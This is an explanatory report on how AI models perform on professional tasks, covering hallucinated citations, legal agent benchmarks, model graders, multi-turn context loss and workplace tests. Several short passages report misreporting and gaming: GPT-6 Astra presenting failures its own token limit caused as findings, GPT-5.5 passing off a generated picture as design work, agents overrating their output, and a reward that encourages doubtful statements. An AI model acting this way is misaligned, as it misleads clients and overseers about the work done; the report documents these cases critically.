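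Even the best of these results would be poor for a human expert. On average, an Opus answer with five cited medical claims would contain one or two that failed. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup, an automated checker for medical answers, to test GPT-4o with web search. Sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The questions and grading differed from those in the Opus test, so the similarity to Opus's 29.2% doesn't show that models had stopped improving.

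The legal results come from many of the same questions as the Stanford audit, but they don't show whether commercial legal tools have improved. Opus and GPT-5.2 are general models searching the open web, while the audited products search legal databases. HalluHard also counts failed claims, while the audit counted answers containing any failure. A typical answer contains several claims, so a 33% rate is worse in HalluHard than in the audit.

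All the models in HalluHard's published results came out in 2025, and scores improved rapidly between releases, so current models may do considerably better. Without search or extended reasoning, GPT-5 had an average failure rate of 71.8% across the four fields, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, had a rate of 58.8%. Larger size also helped, as the small GPT-5-nano had a failure rate of 85.1%.

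### Invented references and unsupported claims

An overall failure rate combines references that aren't genuine with genuine references that don't support the claim, and these two problems need different checks. Fan and colleagues report the first problem separately for the research questions, so subtracting its rate from the overall rate gives the rate of the second.

| Model, research questions | Reference missing or wrong | Genuine reference, claim unsupported | Passed both checks |
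|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search cut reference failures by about four-fifths in both models. For GPT-5.2, though, the share of claims citing a real source that did not support them barely changed. Close to half of the claims still lacked support with search, but a user who checked only whether the sources existed would have thought that search had almost solved the problem.

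GPT-5.2 represented its sources better with search. Of its claims with genuine references, 66% were unsupported without search and 49% with it, though search also produced many more genuine references. For Opus, the unsupported share fell from 74% to 24%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two models comes partly from the sources they cite. GPT-5.2 more often cites research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models can't open directly from a search link, so it may have only a title, an abstract or a snippet to work from. Claude Opus cites more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read in full. If this is right, Opus scores better partly by citing sources that are less useful to specialists, who would usually want the original paper. Giving the model the full text might be a fairly simple remedy.

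The researchers attribute the larger pattern to names appearing online more often than details. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its exact findings may appear only in the paper. The coding results fit this explanation, since nonexistent functions and arguments outnumbered nonexistent packages. The differences between programming languages also fit it. GPT-5 had failures in 28.7% of its Python answers and 62.0% of its answers in Elixir, a much less common language.

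The same researchers then asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Some were about real works by little-known artists or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were about paintings, papers and mountains that don't exist, such as "Mount Everbriar". Models abstained more often on the invented items and made more errors on the obscure ones.

This supports the earlier suggestion that partial familiarity is more dangerous than complete ignorance. A test using only invented cases or drugs would therefore overstate how well a model handles the obscure real ones that specialists ask about.

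### Later answers and longer reasoning

Failure rates in law, research and medicine rose as the conversations went on. Each time the model answers, it receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, and Fan and colleagues argue that it builds on them. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later answers, and Opus repeated 10 of its 256.

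Repetition on that scale can explain only part of the increase. The simulated user was also told to ask specific follow-up questions, and a narrower question about case law or a treatment probably needs a more obscure source. In coding, failure rates fell over the conversation, which the researchers attribute to the tasks becoming narrower. Fixing one function gives a model fewer opportunities to invent things than building a whole program. A lawyer could keep earlier false references from being repeated by starting a new conversation, but the narrower question would be just as hard.

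More reasoning before answering had mixed effects. The next table shows the results for legal questions answered without search. The last column gives the number of different references in the claims examined.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Failed claims | Different references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
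| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 improved a lot with some reasoning, but more reasoning helped little. Opus hardly changed. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, so they make more claims that can fail. Opus cited almost 50% more references at high effort than at low effort and the same share of them failed, so its user would have had more sources to check.

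The gain for GPT-5.2 was also mostly in law. Medium reasoning lowered its failure rate from 79.4% to 75.3% in research and left it about the same in medicine. That makes sense if the model lacked the facts, because it can't recover the contents of a forgotten paper by reasoning for longer, but it can get them by searching and reading what it finds.

### Automatic checking of citations

Checking that a reference exists is easy to automate, even on a very large scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers by small or early-career teams. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Since an audit of public records found these errors, most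 must have been detectable, and they were missed largely because nobody checked.

Companies that sell checkers for legal citations report high accuracy. AI Seer, for example, announced in a press release that its checker had correctly classified 88 of 90 test items drawn from US federal court opinions. With only 90 items, two errors are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 92%, even if the items resemble what lawyers would submit. The total also doesn't separate false citations that the checker accepted from sound ones that it rejected. That distinction matters to a law firm because an accepted false citation could mislead a judge, while rejecting a sound one only wastes a few minutes.

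Deciding whether a source supports a claim is harder. To test HalluHard's judge, two postgraduates spent around ten hours labelling about 120 claims from ten research answers. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic checkers with the labels the two had settled on. The first row shows how often the two postgraduates agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
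|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older checker | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three checkers were less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim than at judging whether the source exists. SAFE reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, and this accounted for about half of the cases where it was wrong about support and HalluHard's judge was right. In one such case, a long review of particle physics did support the claim, but the extracts didn't include the relevant passage. A firm choosing a citation checker should therefore find out whether it reads whole documents.

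HalluHard's judge wrongly rejected some claims and wrongly accepted others. Annotators accepted a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck, but the judge rejected it because the answer added sample questions for physics teachers that aren't in the book. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with the judge 86% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim, but the judge accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that doesn't appear in the cited court decision. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, HalluHard's failure rates could be wrong by 12 to 14 percentage points. The examples suggest that the errors partly cancel out.

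The judge runs on GPT-5-mini, a small model that did badly at writing answers. Without search, 92.6% of its own cited claims on the research questions failed. But when it was given the source text, its verdicts matched human judgments about seven times out of eight. Comparing a claim with a passage is much easier than recalling both, so a separate checking step can help even when the checking model has less knowledge than the model that wrote the answer.

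A second model can also check an answer for false statements, whether or not the answer cites anything. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on facts about its author's life. The best judge models reached an F1 score of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. A judge with a score of 0.93 could catch every error but have 13% of its warnings be false, or give no false warnings but miss 13% of the errors. One person's biography is a much simpler subject than a legal argument, in which a statement can be accurate and still misleading.

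A checker's usefulness depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and a lawyer runs it on a memorandum with 50 cited claims. If 15 of them are unsupported, close to the rate for Opus with search, the checker will flag about 17 claims, 13 or 14 of them correctly, and miss one or two errors.

If a better model writes the memorandum and only two claims are unsupported, the same checker will flag about seven claims, roughly five of them wrongly. The lawyer still has far less to read than all 50 sources. But people may start to ignore warnings if most of them are false, so a checker needs a lower rate of false alarms as the models it checks improve.

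## Tests on complete professional assignments

Some testers give an AI system the files for a whole assignment, ask for a finished document and grade it much as a senior colleague would. In a large legal test of this kind, the best system meets about 94% of the graders' requirements but fully completes only about one assignment in five. Hallucinations can explain very few of its failures, although they seem to cause many more failures in some other systems.

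### How Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark works

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. It tests agents, models that work through a job in many steps and use tools to do things such as open files and edit documents. Harvey broke real client matters in 24 areas of law into 1,250 tasks of the kind a partner gives a junior lawyer (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*).

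LAB's instructions average 50 words and state what the partner needs, not how to produce it. The agent also gets a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant, which can include contracts, emails and the firm's templates. The folder contains everything the task requires, so LAB doesn't test how an agent handles a missing crucial fact. Graders mark the finished work against a rubric with an average of 60 pass-or-fail criteria.

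One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Commercial contracts often contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party rights if the company gets a new owner. The partner asks the agent to find these provisions, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder holds eight important contracts along with other documents that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

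Harvey planted nine legal issues in these files and wrote 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue. The criteria cover the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. One of the simpler ones is whether the memo reports that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the agent to calculate the total financial exposure, set out a single timeline for all the consents and waivers, and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

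The agent gets credit for the task only if the memo passes all 57 criteria. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed only 7.1% of tasks. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.1% on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses Harvey's grading method on 120 private tasks. Harvey and Vals AI had corrected some faulty criteria and software in the meantime, so the increase may not be due entirely to better models.

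### Adding a penalty for hallucinations

Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the test in July 2026, also with 120 private tasks. Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). A document that met every criterion passed even if it also contained made-up information.

The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, closes this gap by checking every document against the task's source files. A material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the whole task to zero. The check also records minor errors that are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, but these don't change the score. Artificial Analysis added the check with Harvey, whose studies had found that hallucinations strongly influenced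 which documents lawyers preferred.

The table shows some of the results, each for the highest reasoning effort listed.

| Model | Criteria passed | Tasks passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 95.1% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
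| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 90.6% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law is a version of OpenAI's general model with settings, tools and context for legal work (OpenAI, *Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). Its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is about seven of the 120 tasks. With that many tasks, a score near 20% has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

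Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same score for very different reasons. Muse Spark meets more of the criteria than any other model in the table but also makes up the most information, while GPT-6 Astra makes up very little but meets fewer criteria. A firm that looked only at the share of criteria passed would choose Muse Spark. That share can miss made-up information because a rubric mainly lists what a document should contain, not every false statement it might include.

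### Passing most criteria but few tasks

If a task had 60 criteria and Astra for Law had an independent 94.4% chance of passing each one, it would pass them all about 3.2% of the time (0.944^60). It actually passed 20.8% of the tasks, more than six times that rate.

The likely reason is that failures cluster. An agent that overlooks the Pinnacle licence will probably also fail the criteria on how serious the issue is, how much money it puts at risk and what to do about it. On these figures, Astra for Law misses an average of 3.4 criteria per task. If a fifth of its documents miss none, the rest must miss an average of about 4.2. If all the criteria for an issue passed or failed together, a task with nine issues would have a 60% chance of passing (0.944⁹). The observed rate of about a fifth is between that and the rate expected if each criterion failed independently, which suggests that failures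 are related but that agents also miss single details of issues they have found.

This calculation is rough because tasks have different numbers of criteria. If half of them had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60, but independent failures would give a pass rate of about 16%, because the short tasks would be much easier to complete. Short rubrics could therefore explain some of the apparent clustering, but the structure of the Crestview rubric still makes some clustering very likely.

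For a law firm, clustering means some documents need no correction while others need a lot. The partner doesn't know in advance which are which, so all of them need checking.

### Why the best models fail

Astra for Law lost credit on about 95 of the 120 tasks. It averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at most about four of its documents contained one. It must have missed at least one criterion in each of the other 91 or so. Without any hallucinations, its score could rise only to about 24%. The hallucination check probably misses some errors, since HalluHard's judge disagreed with people on about one in eight claims, but the check would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

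For some other models, hallucinations seem to matter much more. Muse Wonder passed 23.8% of tasks when tested by Vals AI, which applies no hallucination penalty, and 10.0% when tested by Artificial Analysis, which does. GPT-6.2 Astra, which hallucinates far less, passed 16.3% and 15.0%, respectively. Each model met about the same share of criteria in both tests, so the penalty is the most likely reason for Muse Wonder's lower pass rate, although the two testers also use different software and graders.

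Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience's factual questions, but here it produced 0.75 material hallucinations per task, at least ten times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra. Recalling facts and reporting accurately on a set of files are evidently different abilities. Fable 5.2's tendency to guess on AA-Omniscience could also lead it to fill gaps in a client's documents, though neither test can show this. It passed just 5.0% of tasks in the Vals AI run, which doesn't penalise hallucinations, so they aren't its only problem in legal work.

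More thorough checking might reduce the number of missed criteria. In Grupen and colleagues' analysis of the first set of tasks, agents that checked their draft and then changed it had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that drafted without later review did 1.2 points worse. These differences are large given that the best model passed 7.1%. But they are correlations across several models, and a better model may both check more and do better for other reasons. Checking also takes time. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* describes models spending many minutes correcting work that took seconds to write. That is too slow for a chat but may be acceptable for a memo that would take a lawyer hours.

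Larger sets of files are much harder for agents. In LAB Diligence, a separate Harvey test, a single task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents. No standard system passed more than 43.8% of the test's criteria. Harvey raised this to 60.1% by using an agent that delegates parts of the reading to other agents, and by training it further to delegate more. An agent that does well on the ordinary LAB tasks could therefore still miss a lot in a large corporate acquisition.

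### Is all-or-nothing grading too strict?

Grupen and colleagues defend all-or-nothing grading by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful. A missing risk could change the price of the deal or come to light only after the deal closes. This argument is convincing for missed risks, but the criteria also cover formatting choices. An agent that gets one of those wrong loses as much credit as one that overlooks a contract, even though a partner could correct the formatting in a minute.

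A document that passes 59 of 60 criteria may save a lawyer many hours, even if it needs one correction. It earns no credit on LAB, although Harvey expects lawyers to delegate work to agents and review it. The strict score better indicates how often a lawyer could use the work without changes, and the share of criteria passed gives some idea of how much correction it needs. Artificial Analysis also reports how often models come within one or two criteria of a full pass, which is a sensible compromise.

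The scores are also hard to interpret because neither Harvey's first results nor the two outside runs include lawyers' scores for comparison. A competent junior lawyer might fail most tasks too if the first draft had to satisfy every criterion. An earlier comparison had a control group of lawyers, and LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that AI tools often matched or beat them. But most of those tasks were narrower, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions about them.

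All-or-nothing grading also magnifies mistakes in the rubric. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent could satisfy them. If there are about 60 criteria per task, those 17 were only 0.2% of the total. But if each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the graders could not see tracked changes in Word documents, so they could not judge some edits properly. It fixed this before publishing its current results.

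Thomson Reuters, which sells the rival legal product CoCounsel, objects that pass-or-fail criteria can be too lenient. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, gives the example of two memos that both mention the right legal standard. One only states it, while the other applies it to the facts and addresses competing interpretations. Both would pass a criterion that only requires the standard to be mentioned.

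Thomson Reuters has experienced attorneys judge whether each document from its AI system, CoCounsel, is correct, complete, readable and fit for professional use as a whole. On 50 tasks that would take a lawyer about six hours each, they preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer nearly 40% of the time. That is impressive for a system that took less than eight minutes per task. However, the company was testing its own product, and a preference for one document over another doesn't show that either is free of serious errors.

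### Freelance projects judged by people

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index as a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on each project with the version that a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

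The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The testing set-up also improved between the first two scores. Agents could use more than 30 professional applications, work on a project for up to 24 hours, and revise their work after a second agent criticised it. The Center for AI Safety added the second agent because the first tended to overrate its own output, a form of false confidence.

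Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the freelance projects is not directly comparable with its 7.2% on the legal test. The freelance projects involve different skills, and an agent can match a professional's work without meeting every item on a long list. The freelance score is easier to interpret because it is based on a comparison with human work. Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five.

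Finished work can also be deceptive in ways that a test of written facts would not detect. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good, but it came from an image generator. It should have been based on the project's 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought the work was done.

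### Using models as graders

Legal testers use models as graders because reading thousands of long documents would take lawyers too much time. The Center for AI Safety also built a model judge, which inspected the project files for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge's pass mark so that the pass rate for older agents matched the roughly 3% given by human graders. The judge then overrated newer agents, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%.

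The model grader still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so model graders may be fairly good at comparing agents but poor at measuring how good each one is. The problem may be smaller in law, where a grader only has to decide whether a written document contains a particular point. Judging a design project requires opening and using specialist software, which agents do badly. But the freelance results also show that checking a grader on older models' work is not enough, because its errors can grow as the work improves.

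A model used as a grader might also favour its own work or that of related models. Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of three models from different companies and found minimal self-preference. Vals AI averages two, and Harvey repeated its first round of grading with models from several families. Using several graders is a reasonable way to address favouritism, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that they all make.

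Even rare grading errors matter when a document gets no credit if it fails a single criterion. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a document meets, a perfect document with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Graders can also wrongly pass criteria and let flawed documents through, so the published scores could be too high or too low. The testers could find out which by having lawyers grade a sample of the same documents in full.

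### Harvey's commercial interest

Harvey has a great deal at stake in how people measure legal AI. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports that it has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue. LawSites points out that Harvey's choices about what counts as good legal work shape the tasks in LAB. This doesn't make the test unreliable, and Harvey has limited the risk by publishing the main set of tasks and rubrics, letting outside companies run the private set, and reporting results unflattering to every model.

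Harvey's conclusion that the best systems would combine several models deserves more caution. Harvey based it on finding that different models led in different areas of law, and the conclusion suits a company that builds products on models from more than one supplier. GPT-5.5, which led in one of the three groups of practice areas, passed only 2.1% of tasks overall. If Harvey used the same 120 private tasks as the later testers, that is two or three tasks, too few to show that GPT-5.5 is better at any kind of law.

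Harvey also trains its own model, Tenet, on about 1,750 tasks built in the same way as LAB's. Harvey reports that the training raised the model's pass rate on LAB's private tasks by nine percentage points, nearly doubling it. The model also improved on two legal tests from other companies that it had not seen in training, so it seems to have learned more than how to satisfy Harvey's rubrics.

The training reward is a greater concern. A model judge gives credit for the criteria a document meets and the legal issues it resolves, with a bonus for a perfect score. As Harvey describes it, the reward has no deduction for hallucinations. Like right-or-wrong marking, it therefore encourages an agent to add doubtful statements that might satisfy a criterion. Muse Spark's results show that a model can score high on the rubric and still hallucinate often. An obvious improvement would be to add the penalty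 from the newer version of the test to the reward.

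## Tests where the needed context is missing

Harvey's legal test gives the model every document an assignment requires, but real clients and managers often don't. The user may leave out a fact the model could ask for. The fact may be in a file the model could open but doesn't. Some of what a job requires, such as a firm's house style or the reason for a piece of work, may not be written down. Models do clearly worse when a user supplies the facts bit by bit, and they often overlook things nobody has pointed out.

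### How often models ask questions

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, measured how often chatbots ask users for more information. In the study, 130 US adults discussed a health question of their own with Gemini 2.5 Flash, given no special instructions, and with a version adapted to ask about the user's circumstances. Participants shared 112 conversations with the standard model, whose first reply included a clarifying question in 8% of them and no question of any kind in 90%. The adapted version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies.

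Someone who asks what a vaccine protects against can get a full answer without being asked anything. But 73 of the 112 conversations were about the cause of a symptom, where a doctor would normally ask questions. The standard model asked a clarifying question in only about nine first replies. Even if all nine were about symptoms, it asked in only about 12% of the symptom conversations.

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies in more detail, using criteria written by physicians. *Medmarks* (2026) puts the number of criteria at 48,562, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each one carries positive or negative points. One of the seven themes is context-seeking, which means recognising that important information is missing and asking for whatever would help most. For example, if a parent described a baby's fever without giving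 the baby's age, a criterion might reward a model for asking.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that leading models did worst on the theme of interpreting health data, not on context-seeking. Newer models don't always score higher. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports scores of 0.591 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.620 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on HealthBench's psychiatric conversations. These scores combine all kinds of criteria, so they don't show whether the newer model asks better or worse questions. HealthBench also grades only one reply per conversation, so it can reward a good question but can't test what the model does with the answer.

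### One request spread over several messages

Users often give details a few at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measures how this affects language models by dividing 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One is a maths problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the first message asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact. Another language model plays the user and picks the fact that best fits the conversation so far. The conversation ends when the model being tested gives the right answer or the user has no more facts to add.

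Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, maths and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every task when the facts came gradually, losing an average of 39% of its original score. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths. When the same facts came as a list in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the facts explains little of the loss.

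Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (90th percentile) with its bad ones (10th percentile). Good runs scored 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer when new facts contradicted it. The two models tested on requests split into only two parts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had the same problem.

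Repeating the facts helped, but not enough. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of facts in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fact per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One per message, with earlier facts repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

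GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the list of facts with no earlier conversation, and 76.6 when all the facts were repeated together at the end of a conversation. The earlier messages apparently lowered its score by about 14 points. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one and put everything in the first message.

The simulated user is unusually helpful because it eventually supplies every fact, even if the model doesn't ask. But it also reveals exactly one detail per message, which few people do and which makes the conversation harder to handle. The size of the loss could therefore be quite different in ordinary use.

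*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with some newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points when the facts came gradually and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for the small model Qwen3-14B. That is a modest improvement given how much models have advanced on other tests since GPT-4o. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's ability on well-specified tasks doesn't reliably predict how much it loses when the facts come gradually. The five models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

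### Members of the public with medical scenarios

Real people may not know which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to respond as if they were at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

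When given the whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better than these users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing the right action.

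The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In conversations with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, about 26 points below their average with the full scenario. Participants then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions, which accounts for a further drop of at least 34 points. Models could reduce the first loss by asking better questions, but people would still have to recognise the right suggestion among the wrong ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were relevant.

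Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Models also made mistakes about the user's situation. One gave a participant an incomplete US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

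The three models date from 2024 and the participants were not ill, so the figures may not apply to a worried patient using a current chatbot. The comparison with simulated patients will probably stay relevant longer. When another language model replaced the participants, the results were better and only weakly related to the results with real people. Tests with simulated users, like the one with the divided instructions, may therefore make models look more reliable than they would be with the public.

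### Problems the client doesn't raise

Professionals are also expected to notice problems the client hasn't thought of. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes 50 tax assignments that test this along with calculation and drafting. Each assignment comes with files, typically about 30 but up to 123, and an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria tax experts wrote for that assignment.

In one assignment, a client called Anna plans to sell a flat in the US and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Owners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024, so both dates qualify, but she would lose the exclusion if she sold after about the end of August 2027. OpenAI's Astra mentioned this deadline in none of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned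 it in all five.

Anna had supplied the date and the tax rule is public, so Astra had all the information it needed. It answered the question as asked but left out something a good adviser would have added.

Sometimes the client is wrong about the facts. In another assignment, the owner of a company that services industrial silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its field crews shows work in five states, which could affect where it owes tax. An agent that accepted the client's description could do every calculation correctly and still give bad advice. Agents can also make their own assumptions. Opus 5.5 told a separating couple, without verifying it, that they weren't legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that.

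Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at all 50 assignments, as with Anna's, these rates represent 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, too close to say which model is best. The rates also cover arithmetic, evidence and presentation, so they don't show how often an agent failed because it overlooked something the client hadn't raised.

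Surge AI sells training data and the services of human experts to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models lack professional judgment that expert-written data might teach them. But it has published the tax dataset, so others can check whether the assignments and criteria are fair.

### Unwritten standards at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could meet the standards it sets for its own employees. The approach grew out of an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. One researcher tried to hand over some regular tasks to AI agents, and the agents failed all of them.

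The larger test, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

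Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. They point out that the models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so 65% doesn't mean two-thirds of the job is done. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back.

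In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to evaluate other models. It set the limit on how much text each model could generate (the token budget) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

A check for invented facts would not have caught this mistake, because the failures did happen. A researcher who kept the purpose of the experiment in mind would probably have suspected the limit, increased it and run the test again. Astra had chosen the limit itself, so the mistake looks more like poor judgment than missing context, and more background on Epoch might not have prevented it.

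The graphic design task is a better example of a standard that is hard to write down. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model didn't work out from them how much to leave out, and its chart was too cluttered to be easily understood. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Results from GDPval, an earlier test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, suggest the same. In it, experts compare work by models and by professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models did well when they had the brief, the data and the formatting rules. They seemed to do less well in occupations that involve working out what a client really wants or building relationships over time.

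The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work tasks. None met Epoch's employee standard either, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest on Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

These are small tests by one organisation, Epoch, which wrote the tasks and set the standard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping the task probably lowered the average score, since the models still failed the remaining tasks.

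### The benefits and costs of asking first

The most direct remedy is for a model to ask questions before it answers, and many people seem to like this. In a preliminary study by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering to one that answered immediately. In the larger study, participants rated the adapted chatbot as more helpful and better suited to their situation than the standard model, but had no clear preference about which to use for a future question. The researchers didn't test whether the adapted chatbot's answers were more accurate. It also displayed its questions separately from its answers, which may have contributed to the result.

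Asking follow-up questions takes more of the user's time. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the adapted chatbot and 3.3 with the standard one. Conversations about other health questions did not differ significantly in length. Some participants in an earlier round preferred the standard model because their questions didn't need narrowing down.

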